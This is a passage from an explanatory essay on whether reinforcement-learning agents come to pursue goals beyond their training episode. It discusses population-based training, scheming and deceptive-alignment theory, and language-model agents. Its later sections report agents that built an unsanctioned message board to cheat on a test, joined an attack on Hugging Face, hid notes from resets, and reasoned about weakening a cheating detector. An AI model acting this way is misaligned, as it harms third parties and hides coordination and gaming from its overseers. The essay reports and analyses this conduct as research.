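Swapping cut undesired behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests, and no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. Swapping worked less well with only 10 learners and selection after every step, where the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception. With so few learners and such frequent copying, the agent previously in an environment may often have had the same policy as its replacement, in which case cooperators would have benefited other cooperators.

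The remedy failed in a simulation of news recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type of article. It also made them more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the article interested them. Each of 20 small networks learned to predict which article a user would click, and population-based training selected among them for accuracy every 10 steps.

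The networks became accurate sooner with population-based training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only with networks more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. The simulation had change built in, so it can show that an outer loop increases the effect, but not how large the effect would be in a real service.

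Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in this simulation, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. With 20 learners and only 10 steps between selections, no learner could return to a copy in time to benefit from it. Krueger and colleagues instead point out that the copies become increasingly different, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. In the dilemma, by contrast, the copies can differ only in the last action.

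### Populations of game-playing agents

Classical agents have also been trained under outer loops of this kind. The original paper on population-based training applied the method to Atari games, 3D mazes and small StarCraft II tasks, with populations of 10 to 80 agents. The method evaluated each agent on its last ten episodes. It raised the average score on four Atari games from 147% to 181% of a human's.

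An outer loop can favour a sacrifice in one episode only if something carries the benefit to a later one. In the dilemma, the agent's last action carries it. After a full reset of an Atari game, only what the agent has learned can carry it. An agent might play more randomly in early games and lose points, but learn more from the variety and score higher by the next comparison. Population-based training tuned a setting that encourages random play, so it could reward this sacrifice. But the sacrifice would come from the choice of setting, and the policy would not need to represent later games.

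*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which teams of two try to steal each other's flag. A game lasted five minutes, or 4,500 steps, but the agents learned with γ = 0.99, which gave them a horizon of about 7 seconds, like that of the Atari agents. An outer loop of population-based training selected agents for winning whole games and adjusted how many points each agent received internally for events such as picking up a flag.

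In this system, the outer loop extended the period that training took into account from several seconds to a full five-minute game. It could therefore favour agents whose internal rewards led them to give up something early in a game to win at the end. Agents had little to gain from making sacrifices for later games, because the map and players were drawn again for each game, so a well-placed flag or a worn-out opponent could not carry over.

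Games were still linked in one way, because the program usually matched agents of similar strength, using ratings based on past results. An opponent that an agent would beat 80% of the time was only about a fifth as likely to be drawn as an equal one. An agent that lost on purpose would therefore have met weaker players later. But the ratings took opponents' strength into account, and the outer loop used them to decide which agents should copy others, so losing on purpose would have lowered the score used for selection.

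Opponents also learned from their games, but players changed after every game, whereas in the opponent-shaping experiments one learner stayed for the whole trial. *Sample Factory* (2020), which describes a fast training system for first-person games, used a similar outer loop with eight agents. Any agent that won less than half as often as the best one copied the best one's weights.

These systems also lacked the conditions that produced cooperation in the dilemma. After each change of settings, a Capture the Flag agent played 1,000 games, about 4.5 million steps, before the outer loop could change it again, though step counts in such different tasks are not strictly comparable. The population was closer to 10 than to 1,000. The researchers did not test their agents for sacrifices across games, so the case against such sacrifices is based only on how the training worked.

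### Later tests and the limits of a one-number policy

No replication of the dilemma experiment seems to have been published by late 2026. Most of the later work discusses the result or builds theory around the same problem. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A commenter defending the essay explains that the example has to break the independence of episodes, because otherwise a tendency to care about the next episode would stay hidden.

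Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal example of a similar incentive. A recommender can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but each later one scores 100 by his new preferences, so the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to keep exposing him. They call the choice of horizon a useful but imperfect way to control such incentives, since a short horizon can create others. *MONA* (2025) trains agents with a short horizon to discourage them from cheating through multi-step plans, but it does not test whether agents give up reward in one episode for the sake of the next.

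The direct evidence for classical agents comes from very small learners. The REINFORCE result is the most general, because the calculation is the same however many weights the policy has, as long as training counts only the current step and the agent cannot observe its last action. The frequency of cooperation under population-based training is much less likely to carry over, because it depended on the population, the interval and a benefit that arrived on the next step. Carlsmith therefore cites the experiments as a warning that training may reward effects over a longer period than the one a designer calls an episode.

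The cooperating agents could not represent a next episode. Each agent's policy was only a fixed probability of cooperating, and population-based training copied the probabilities that had coincided with high rewards. A commenter makes a similar point about *non myopia stories*, a 2023 review of ways an AI could come to care about later episodes. The review describes a hypothetical outer loop that selects agents for collecting stamps over many days. The commenter replies that this would produce agents that repeat whatever led to stamps in the past, not necessarily agents that work out the consequences of each action.

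A policy that consists of a single number also can't represent the highest-scoring strategy in this test. The outer loop judged agents only by their reward on the last step of each interval, so an agent with a clock could have cooperated until that step and then defected, for a final reward of 0.5 instead of 0. Like the Hopper that dived just before its time limit, it would have given up later reward that no longer counted.

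## Arguments about why goals beyond the episode did or did not form

The cooperating agents in the prisoner's dilemma gave up reward for the sake of a later step, even though they could not represent one. Conversely, an agent might come to care about later episodes even though training never counted them. For classical agents, the cases for and against this rest mostly on argument and depend partly on what counts as an episode.

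### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers chose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the action's consequences. A goal is beyond-episode only if it extends past the incentivized episode.

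If training runs from January to July, nothing that happens after July can affect an update, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long. It is usually far shorter. For DQN playing Breakout, it lasted at most one ball.

A designer can misjudge how long an episode is. Carlsmith's example is a language model that learns to predict one word fragment at a time. Training also rewards computation at one position that helps with predictions at later ones, so a designer who calls each prediction an episode might wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to look further ahead.

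Carlsmith writes that we can know "by definition" that training does not directly push a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode. A commenter on the essay called the concept confused, arguing that a definition can settle which consequences produce the updates, but not which goals result. If researchers could read a network's goals from its weights and immediately rewarded it for caring about next year, all the reward would arrive within the episode, yet training would push hard towards a beyond-episode goal. Similar pressure could arise in less contrived cases, whenever performing well within the episode tends to go together with caring about what happens later. The commenter compares this to keeping x small, which also keeps x² small.

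Carlsmith does not appear to have answered this comment, but he already concedes much of it in the essay. He allows that a longer-term goal might earn more reward within the episode, for example if a company rewards a model for actions that its managers expect to raise long-term profit. He would still call that goal beyond-episode, because only the managers' predictions, not the profit itself, affect the model's updates.

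The remaining disagreement is largely about words, though the commenter is right that training can favour a goal without directly rewarding it. This distinction matters less for Atari agents, because their reward was the change in the game score and nobody judged whether a move was likely to help in future games.

### Goals that extend across parameter updates

An earlier account states the requirement in terms of weight updates instead of time. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a trained network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, which may differ from the one it was trained on. They call such a network deceptively aligned if it behaves well only to avoid modification, which is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming. They give three conditions for this:

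- Its objective must extend across parameter updates, so that it concerns what happens after training has changed the weights.
- It must be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually.

A network whose objective does not extend across updates has no reason to influence them, so it pursues that objective directly. If it does not know that training selects for certain behavior, it has no reason to give up anything now, because it expects the same later gains whatever it does. If the threat of modification never ends, the network never gains from behaving well.

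Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B. It makes five runs, and training can change its weights only after the first two. If it goes to B on either of those, training permanently changes its objective to A. If the robot has all this information and plans to reach B as often as possible across all five runs, it goes to A on the first two and to B on the last three. If it went to B on the first run, it would get there only once.

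The example assumes that the robot knows which run it is in. A classical policy that receives only its position on the grid has to follow the same rule on every run. If the rule is to go to A, the robot never reaches B. If the rule is to go to B, it gets there once, before training changes its objective. (Choosing at random, with B slightly favoured, would raise the average only to about 1.13 visits.) Among fixed routes, the robot's best plan is therefore the one it would follow if it cared about the current run alone:

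| | Wants B in this run | Wants B in as many runs as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which run it is in and how training works | B on the first run | A, A, B, B, B |
| Receives only its position | B on the first run | B on the first run |

### Five explanations for the missing foothold

Several facts about classical training could each help explain why goals beyond the episode did not develop. Some are better supported than others, and two of them work against each other.

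#### Training did not count later reward

In a forum exchange, *How do you even tell that an algorithm is optimizing something?*, one participant says that most algorithms in common use converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward of each episode, but that this is not obvious for any given algorithm until somebody proves it. The Q-learner that kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma shows why such a proof is useful.

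Carlsmith was unsure whether one mechanism could create incentives that extend across episodes. Many algorithms strengthen an action according to how much better than expected it turned out. If an agent cannot tell whether the previous episode left it a good or bad start, every good start brings more reward than expected, which might reinforce whatever policy leads to good starts. The REINFORCE calculation for the prisoner's dilemma rules this out, on average, for policy-gradient methods.

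Training did not build a concern for later episodes because the return excluded reward from those episodes. This exclusion does not explain why such a concern could not have arisen some other way, since it did not penalize agents for pursuing later reward.

#### One episode could not affect the next

After a full reset in Atari or chess, the new game kept nothing from the previous episode, but many classical agents trained without such complete isolation. When DQN lost a ball in Breakout, its training episode ended and the next began with the remaining bricks. Physical robots wore down their grippers over many episodes, and self-play agents faced opponents that had learned from earlier games. Isolation cannot be the whole reason these agents had no incentive to prepare for the next episode, because their returns still counted only rewards from the current one.

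Isolating episodes from each other may protect a beyond-episode goal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) argues that training corrects such goals mainly when episodes interact. In its example, a model does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for admitting how it did it. A model that cares about reward in future tasks might hide a trick so that its developers don't block it, and would then score badly on the confession. If episodes never interact, the model never faces this choice, so it shows no low-scoring behavior for training to correct.

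#### The policy received no information about training

Carlsmith divides the knowledge a schemer needs into general information about the world, including how machine learning works, and self-locating information, such as which model it is and what its training rewards. He suspects that a schemer could manage with little self-locating information. It might reason that, whoever it is and whatever the year, it should score well now and gain power later. But that reasoning takes a lot of general knowledge, which DQN could not have learned from its input of four video game frames at a time.

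Hubinger and colleagues describe two main ways in which an agent could learn about its training. The updates could instil the knowledge, because an agent that knows more about what is rewarded can score higher. The agent could also work it out from its inputs while running, much as humans discovered evolution. They suggest that even agents with quite modest abilities might learn the effects of updates as they learn any other regularity in their environment.

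It is hard to picture an Atari agent detecting an update to its network, because the update changes the network's weights but nothing in the four screen frames the agent receives. Some classical agents received more information. The Adaptive Agent's inputs included the number of episodes left in its trial, and M-FOS received the parameters of both players' latest policies, but neither agent's inputs described the updates to its own network.

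This explanation has the strongest support of the five because it is based on the inputs designers gave the networks, while the others depend partly on theories about what training favours.

#### Representing the next episode would not have helped

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can build up knowledge in small pieces when each piece raises the score. By the same reasoning, training has no gradient toward knowledge that does not raise the score. Suppose one unit in a Breakout agent's network estimated the points available in the next game. Because every game starts the same way after a full reset, the best estimate for a given policy is the same on every frame. A constant cannot help the network choose a better move or predict the rest of the current game. No gradient would push training to build the unit, and a penalty on large weights would slightly discourage it.

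Agents that could benefit from information beyond the current episode provide a rough test of this argument. RL² carried useful information from one episode to the next, and the value estimate in Montezuma's Revenge apparently reflected the prospect of a new game after a programming error let the score count across game overs. Networks of this kind could evidently learn something about later episodes when training rewarded it. This makes it more likely that ordinary agents did not learn it because training did not reward it, rather than because they were incapable.

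Networks also learn features that do not increase reward, as by-products of learning others, so the lack of a gradient toward a goal beyond the episode does not prove that no such goal formed. In Breakout, DQN learned the value of a full wall of bricks because every game started with one. That was half of what it needed to value the next game, but the done flag kept this value out of the target for the last ball of the current game.

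#### Training penalised giving up current reward

Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The model calculates that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends the time writing a passionate letter to the world, asking for a solution within the next century. The letter earns no reward, so training pushes the model away from whatever motivated the letter. A model that does nothing so drastic may still lose some reward by wasting effort on consequences after the episode.

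However, training can penalise a sacrifice only if the agent makes one. When episodes are perfectly isolated, an agent cannot gain anything in the next episode by giving up points now, unless it understands how training will change its weights. The penalty therefore had little effect in the Atari games where episodes were most isolated, because an agent with a goal beyond the episode but no way to pursue it would have played like any other.

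Designers can deliberately give a model opportunities to pursue goals beyond the episode. Carlsmith suggests offering a coin-collecting model the chance to give up coins in the current episode for more coins later, and training against the choice if the model accepts. He expects this to work best before the model understands its training, because a scheming model that does understand it might decline the offer to protect its goal.

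### Short training and long goals

The opposing case begins with Carlsmith's example of a model that is rewarded only for coins it collects within a ten-minute window, but might learn to want coins forever. The short-term and long-term goals can lead to exactly the same reward. Training updates depend on the model's behavior and reward, so if one goal forms rather than the other, something other than reward must be the cause.

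One argument for why goals beyond the episode might form is that they are simpler. Carlsmith suggests that goals have no time limits by default, and that making a model indifferent to what happens after a deadline takes extra work. *non myopia stories* similarly argues that collecting stamps indefinitely is a simpler goal than collecting them until 11:59 pm today. But Carlsmith gives simplicity only modest weight. He thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, and he is not convinced that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

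The argument has a further weakness for classical agents, because it assumes that the network stores a description of its goal and that a deadline would make this description longer. DQN's network stored estimates of future points. The training code ended the return at game over, so the cut-off needed no extra weights.

A model may also measure time in units that do not match calendar time. A simulated robot's time passes in steps, and its designers can pause the simulation or run it at a hundred times normal speed. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because a limit learned in steps may cover a much longer period once the model acts in the real world. The clock in OpenAI Five's inputs measured game time, but the agent acted only in the game, so this mismatch never arose.

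#### Slack

Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training lets a model fall short of the reward it could earn. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to one whose staff only have to make some money sometimes. With enough slack, a beyond-episode goal could survive even if it made the model earn somewhat less reward.

The coin collector could come to want coins forever even if training left no slack, meaning no tolerance for lower reward, because that goal need not reduce its reward. Carlsmith distinguishes slack from the variety of situations in training. If the only gold things a model meets are coins, even the strictest training cannot separate wanting coins from wanting gold. Similarly, if the model can only affect coins within the episode, no amount of training pressure can separate wanting coins within the episode from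 wanting them forever.

#### The analogy with evolution

Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected humans for the effects their actions will have in a trillion years. Yet some people try to influence the very distant future. Carlsmith takes this as an example of selection over one period producing goals that extend far beyond it.

The example disproves any general rule that goals cannot extend beyond the process that shaped them, but it is a much weaker guide to what will happen in machines. On one account, people arrive at such goals by reflecting on their messy desires and deciding what they really want. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this, since many people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term aims. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate their framework but do not expect the analogy to hold up under close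 scrutiny. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that culture, not just selection among our ancestors, explains a huge amount of human motivation. An Atari agent had no culture and no process for reflecting on its desires.

Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes also raise the risk of beyond-episode goals somewhat, since they teach a model to think about distant consequences, and a goal that extends past the episode could draw on that habit. But he notes that the basic argument against such goals is the same for an episode of five minutes and one of a month, because neither gives a model any reason to care about the year five trillion. OpenAI Five's horizon of up to 14 minutes was longer than that of most classical agents.

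#### Six routes to a longer goal

*non myopia stories* lists six ways a system could come to care about what happens after its episode. Most of its examples involve an AI rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day.

| Route | Example | Did classical agents meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating people or other agents with long-term goals | A language model plays the part of a business owner | Rarely; those that imitated people copied short demonstrations |
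| A bias towards simpler goals | Collecting stamps indefinitely | Doubtful, without a stored description of the goal |
| An outer loop | Every 50 days, the best collectors replace the worst | Some did, through population-based training |
| Trade with other agents or copies | Today's collector helps tomorrow's, expecting that yesterday's did the same | No; they could not reason about copies |
| Reward based on predicted effects | A programmer rewards new code for the users it is likely to attract | Rarely; most reward came from the game or simulator |
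| A longer goal that earns more reward by causing deception | A collector that wants blue stamps collects every colour to avoid modification | No; they did not know about training |

Only the outer loop has any direct experimental support in classical agents, from the very small learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the route through deception, training lengthens the system's goal because a longer-term goal makes it behave better. Carlsmith doubts that training could easily produce this change, since it proceeds in tiny steps and each step would have to raise the reward. He thinks a tiny change to the synapses of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family probably could not make him devoted to the far future. But he adds that intuitions about small steps can mislead, as they did for people who thought eyes could not evolve. Classical agents could not have developed longer-term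 goals this way in any case. Because they had no knowledge of training, a longer-term goal would not have led them to deceive, so it would have earned no extra reward.

### Two goals with the same behaviour

The coin example also shows why behaviour cannot settle the question. Let R(a) be the number of coins the model collects in this episode if it takes action a, and let C be the number it collects in all other episodes. The two goals then score the action as follows:

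coins in these ten minutes: R(a)

coins for ever: R(a) + C

If the episodes are isolated, the total reward from the other episodes, C, is the same whatever the model does now, so adding it to every option does not change which option is best. If going left yields 3 coins, going right yields 5 and the other episodes yield 40 in total, then left and right are worth 3 and 5 under the short goal, which counts only this episode, and 43 and 45 under the long goal, which counts every episode. Going right is better under both goals, and the two goals also agree on the best option in every other situation the model could face.

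Now the wall has a slot. A coin dropped into it disappears, and three coins appear in the next episode. Using the slot means one fewer coin under the short goal and two more under the long goal, but a model with the long goal would use it deliberately only if it knew what the slot did.

| | The slot does nothing | The slot works, but the model doesn't know | The slot works and the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
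| Wants coins in these ten minutes | Keeps the coin | Keeps the coin | Keeps the coin |
| Wants coins for ever | Keeps the coin | Keeps the coin | Uses the slot |

Ordinary Atari agents were in the first two columns. With a full reset, an agent's play could affect the next game only through its weights, and the agents knew nothing about how their play changed those. Someone who initially thought the two goals equally likely should therefore still think so after watching a million games.

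The absence of scheming in classical agents is therefore weak evidence that their goals were short-term. It is stronger evidence that they lacked knowledge or opportunity, because agents with both and a long-range goal should sometimes have made visible sacrifices. The agents' inputs and the reset code independently confirm that one or both were usually missing.

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the point to other motives. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, several rival accounts of what AI systems will want share the justification that each motive leads to behaviour that training rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that, as a result, a system that seeks reward, one that seeks long-term power and one with a set of habits tuned to its training could all behave identically until deployment gives them new options. It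 also cautions that this approach leaves out reflection, which might matter most.

An agent's goal could also cover less time than the episode without anyone noticing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes systems that care only about the return on a single action, and notes that they would typically behave the same way as systems that care about the reward for the whole episode.

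For near-future systems that seek reward, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* tentatively gives a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode. It gives a 25% chance that they care about later episodes and behave well in training to protect that goal, and a 20% chance that they care about later episodes but do not protect the goal. These estimates are about language models, which have some concept of themselves before reinforcement learning begins. According to the essay, a small change to such a model's weights could switch it from one goal to the other, because both goals aim at reward and differ mainly in whose reward counts.

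Carlsmith treats it as unsettled whether models form goals beyond the episode, even in simple training on short episodes. In a reply to critics, he writes that it would be a "significant source of comfort" to be confident that a model rewarded for coins in one episode would not come to care about coins in general. He would want this to be true even before the model was trained not to trade current coins for later ones.

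### Policies without goals

Perhaps the Atari agents had no goals at all, even within an episode. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because a person did the searching for an object that would do the job. DQN only compared its estimates for a handful of joystick moves, which is a very limited kind of search, and PPO's policy did not make even that comparison.

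If a policy has no goal, the question of how far its goal extends has no answer, and the coin example does not apply. Scheming also becomes a much odder idea, as Carlsmith accepts for models that are only loosely goal-directed. But this view is not needed to explain the absence of scheming, since a lack of knowledge would have prevented even an agent with goals from scheming.

AlphaZero can more plausibly be said to have a goal than most classical agents. Commenters on *non myopia stories* argued about its predecessor, AlphaGo. One distinguished the whole program, which plans with an explicit model of the game, from its policy network, which on its own only turns positions into moves. Another replied that planners outperform purely reactive systems, so selection should favour them. AlphaZero's search stopped at the end of the game, so we don't need to infer from its play how far its plans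 extended.

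## Comparison with language-model agents that can leave traces between runs

Language-model agents offer a way to test these explanations because they share only some of the Atari agents' conditions. Such an agent is a large language model trained first to predict text and then, through reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Its working memory is its context, the text it receives at each step, including its instructions and a record of what it has done so far.

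Training usually still runs in episodes. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes a common setup for agents that learn from automatically checked results, which uses a single reward at the end of each episode and γ = 1. Without a discount, only the end of the episode limits the objective's time horizon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an episode can end when the agent signals that it has finished or when it reaches a terminal state, and some training cuts off runs that get too long.

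| Condition | Atari agent after a full reset | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| The return stops when the episode ends | Yes | Usually |
| The next episode starts with an empty working memory | Yes | Usually, though the agent may find old notes |
| The environment keeps nothing from earlier episodes | Yes | Only if runs share no files, code or servers |
| The policy has no concept of training or later episodes | Yes | No |

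The last row describes the biggest change. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, model names and new versions, so it can represent a later run without having been rewarded for doing so. The best-supported explanation for why classical agents did not scheme was that they lacked this knowledge, and that explanation does not apply to language models.

### Training that credits the next episode

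Some researchers deliberately extend the return across episodes, as RL² did for recurrent networks. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent attempts the same task several times. The environment resets before each attempt, but the full transcript of earlier attempts stays in the context. The language model can therefore use a written record of its earlier actions, whereas the recurrent RL² agent sometimes failed to retain the location of a maze's target.

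*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, a method that also groups episodes into trials. The agent writes a reflection on how an episode went, and training rewards the reflection according to the score in the next episode. The reflection can only help the agent after a reset, because the episode it describes is already over.

LaMer also credits actions in one episode with reward from later ones, using a separate discount factor between episodes. In a trial of two episodes with scores R₁ and R₂, and no discounting within an episode, the first episode's actions get credit for

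R₁ + γR₂

where γ is the discount between episodes. *MAGE* (2026) builds on this but rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before. The second episode's reward is then R₂ − R₁, and the first episode's actions get credit for

R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁) = (1 − γ)R₁ + γR₂

With γ = 1, the first score cancels out altogether, and the first episode matters only as preparation for the second.

Suppose an agent can play safe and score 1 in each of two episodes, or experiment and score 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The table gives the credit for the first episode under each method.

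| Discount between episodes | LaMer: play safe | LaMer: experiment | MAGE: play safe | MAGE: experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Under LaMer, experimenting is worth giving up a good first score when the discount factor is above one half. Under MAGE, the threshold is one third, so experimenting is worthwhile only under MAGE when the discount factor is between one third and one half.

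As with RL², the incentivized episode here is the whole trial, so an agent can experiment early or write a useful reflection without having a beyond-episode goal. But its notes are in ordinary language, so any agent that finds one can read it, whereas a hidden state is of little use to any network except the one that produced it.

### A message board between isolated runs

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of them meant to work alone, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, read the agents' messages and written reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a shared internal service and set up an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages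 and files in less than a week, mostly about how to cheat on the test. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Every agent had its own context and its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, much as every Atari game has its own emulator. But the sandboxes all used the same service for installing software, and nothing restored that service when a run ended. The physical robots had the same problem with a table that shifted a little during each attempt, but the service also contained written instructions left from earlier runs.

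The board let agents keep information through resets. Some sandboxes reverted to an earlier state in the middle of a run. METR explains that this also rolled back the agent's own memory, but left its messages on the board. Agents apparently began saving copies of their notes there for this reason. Some also passed on what they knew as their runs were ending. For example, the agent that had started the board gave its research to a newer agent with the same task. A later group rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first group's method of signing messages.

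#### Erasing the board but keeping the weights

There had been an earlier board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own. In early July the service broke down under the agents' activity, and the security team rebuilt it, which erased the board. By 8 July, agents in the new evaluation had built another.

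OpenAI adds in its technical report that the model behind most of this activity had trained while the earlier board existed. Rebuilding the service removed the messages, but the model kept its weights and whatever it had learned from that period. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the model think of a message board more readily. That seems plausible, but no experiment compared the model with one trained without a board, and an agent stuck on an impossible task might have thought of asking for help anyway.

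OpenAI's review also suggests that unauthorised communication between agents began when some of them, during training, wrote notes into shared systems, often as an external memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from exercises in which agents were supposed to collaborate through an official tool, and says that training then reinforced it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

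An ordinary episodic return could reinforce much of this behavior. An agent that asks for a missing file and receives it scores higher in its own run. If it only gives an answer away, its return does not include the benefit to others. But OpenAI's illustration of a typical message offers the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. Agents could learn to post such messages because of the replies, and help later agents as a side effect.

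Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors found a separate case, described in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki while working on timed questions that required looking things up online. They saved and shared answers there. One noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ, which would be deleted last. The agent had worked out how this reset operated and prepared for it, but the wiki contains no evidence of why it wanted the page to last. Von Arx and her co-authors could read only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, and do not know whether the runs were training or testing.

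#### Whose success the agents wanted

METR had AI tools sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
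| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Taken at face value, they mostly fit agents that wanted to pass their own test. A smaller number said they wanted to help others, and some of these ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt in order to send the board information that would arrive after they had stopped running. One agent wrote that it would never see the result but that going ahead would be altruistic, a thought no Atari agent could have formed, whatever its training had rewarded.

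These agents resemble the coin collector whose wall has a working slot and who knows what the slot does. Dropping a coin in gives up something now to benefit another run. But many of the agents that volunteered thought their own run would earn nothing anyway, because they had seen an answer that other agents had obtained by cheating and wrongly believed the scorer would fail them for it. One decided to end its run early after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Even a slight tendency to help is enough to explain a sacrifice when the agent thinks it has almost nothing to lose. By contrast, an agent that still expected to pass removed an experiment it had prepared for the board, because it judged the risk to its own task to be greater than the benefit.

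Such a tendency could have come from the exercises in collaboration, and METR notes that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. Neither explanation requires the agents to want reward in later episodes, let alone to plan to gain power after training. The agents also broke the rules of a test and wrote openly about doing so, which a schemer would not do. In the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to falsify their records said their aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. This is evidence against scheming only to the extent that the agents wrote down their real reasons.

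METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of the investigators confirmed that they had not studied the ends of runs either. An agent's last steps would have been a good place to look for a goal that extends past its run, because by then the agent can do little more to raise its own score.

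### Reward in this run or in every run

An agent might also care about later runs because it regards them as its own. The online essay on whether AIs will pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward explains how this could happen. The text that a language model learns from mostly refers to an AI system as a single entity with the model's name, not as a separate individual in each conversation. Developers may then train the model to have one stable character before most of its reinforcement learning. By the time the model discovers that some behaviour earns reward, it may most naturally identify with its weights, which all its runs share. It would then count reward in other episodes as its own.

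The weights also connected every episode of a classical agent, but its policy had no way to represent them, whereas a language model can identify with its weights. The essay offers one piece of evidence for this, which it calls weak. Researchers asked a model to write instructions for a classifier that would detect cheating, and the model reasoned about how to weaken them subtly, even though nobody was going to use the classifier in that episode. But the researchers had built this model specifically to cheat. The essay also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests, by contrast, that it partly identifies with the single run.

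#### When contact between runs penalises a wider goal

On the other side, the essay argues that training penalises the wider goal when episodes interact, as they do when a model has to confess its tricks in a separate episode. The same can happen with shared code. If several copies of a model work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that stops to help another scores lower, even if the project as a whole turns out better. A copy also loses time if it leaves clues for future runs or tries to influence how a grader will judge them, and a monitor may catch it. These losses could narrow the model's goal to the current episode. They could also teach the model to hide the wider goal until training is over, which would require it to understand what training does to it.

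According to the essay, current training mostly lacks such interactions, though more training with several agents would add them. OpenAI's message boards suggest that they can also appear by accident. However, the argument requires both contact between runs and some sacrifice by the run that helps another. On the boards, sharing an answer took little effort and often brought one in return. Training on such exchanges would do little to discourage a goal that covered every run, and might even favour it.

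The essay estimates a 55% chance that near-future reward-seekers will have the narrow goal, a 25% chance that they will have a wider goal and protect it, and a 20% chance that they will have a wider goal but not protect it. These figures are the author's judgement, not measurements. The author leans towards the narrow goal because near-future models will probably be bad at protecting their goals, their idea of themselves is probably easy to change, some training episodes will probably interact, and Claude Opus 4.6 already shows occasional signs of identifying with a single run. Most of these reasons are predictions that could be wrong, so the figures are best read as showing that the author finds both kinds of goal quite likely.

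Notes left between runs could also change a model's goal after training. The essay suggests that earlier copies of a model might leave notes that shift later copies from the narrow goal to the wider one. A small shift would hardly alter what a copy does in its current run, so even a copy that cared only about that run would have little reason to resist. In classical agents, such a shift would have required a change to the weights. Nobody has shown notes shifting language models' goals in this way, but OpenAI did see agents adopt aims from one another. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then continued once another agent had posted a go-ahead.

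#### Testing for the difference

Researchers disagree about whether current models seek reward outside training. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that a model that always pursued reward on the episode would be far more annoying and less useful in everyday work than the models people use. Another replies that this argument relies too heavily on personal experience, which varies from person to person.

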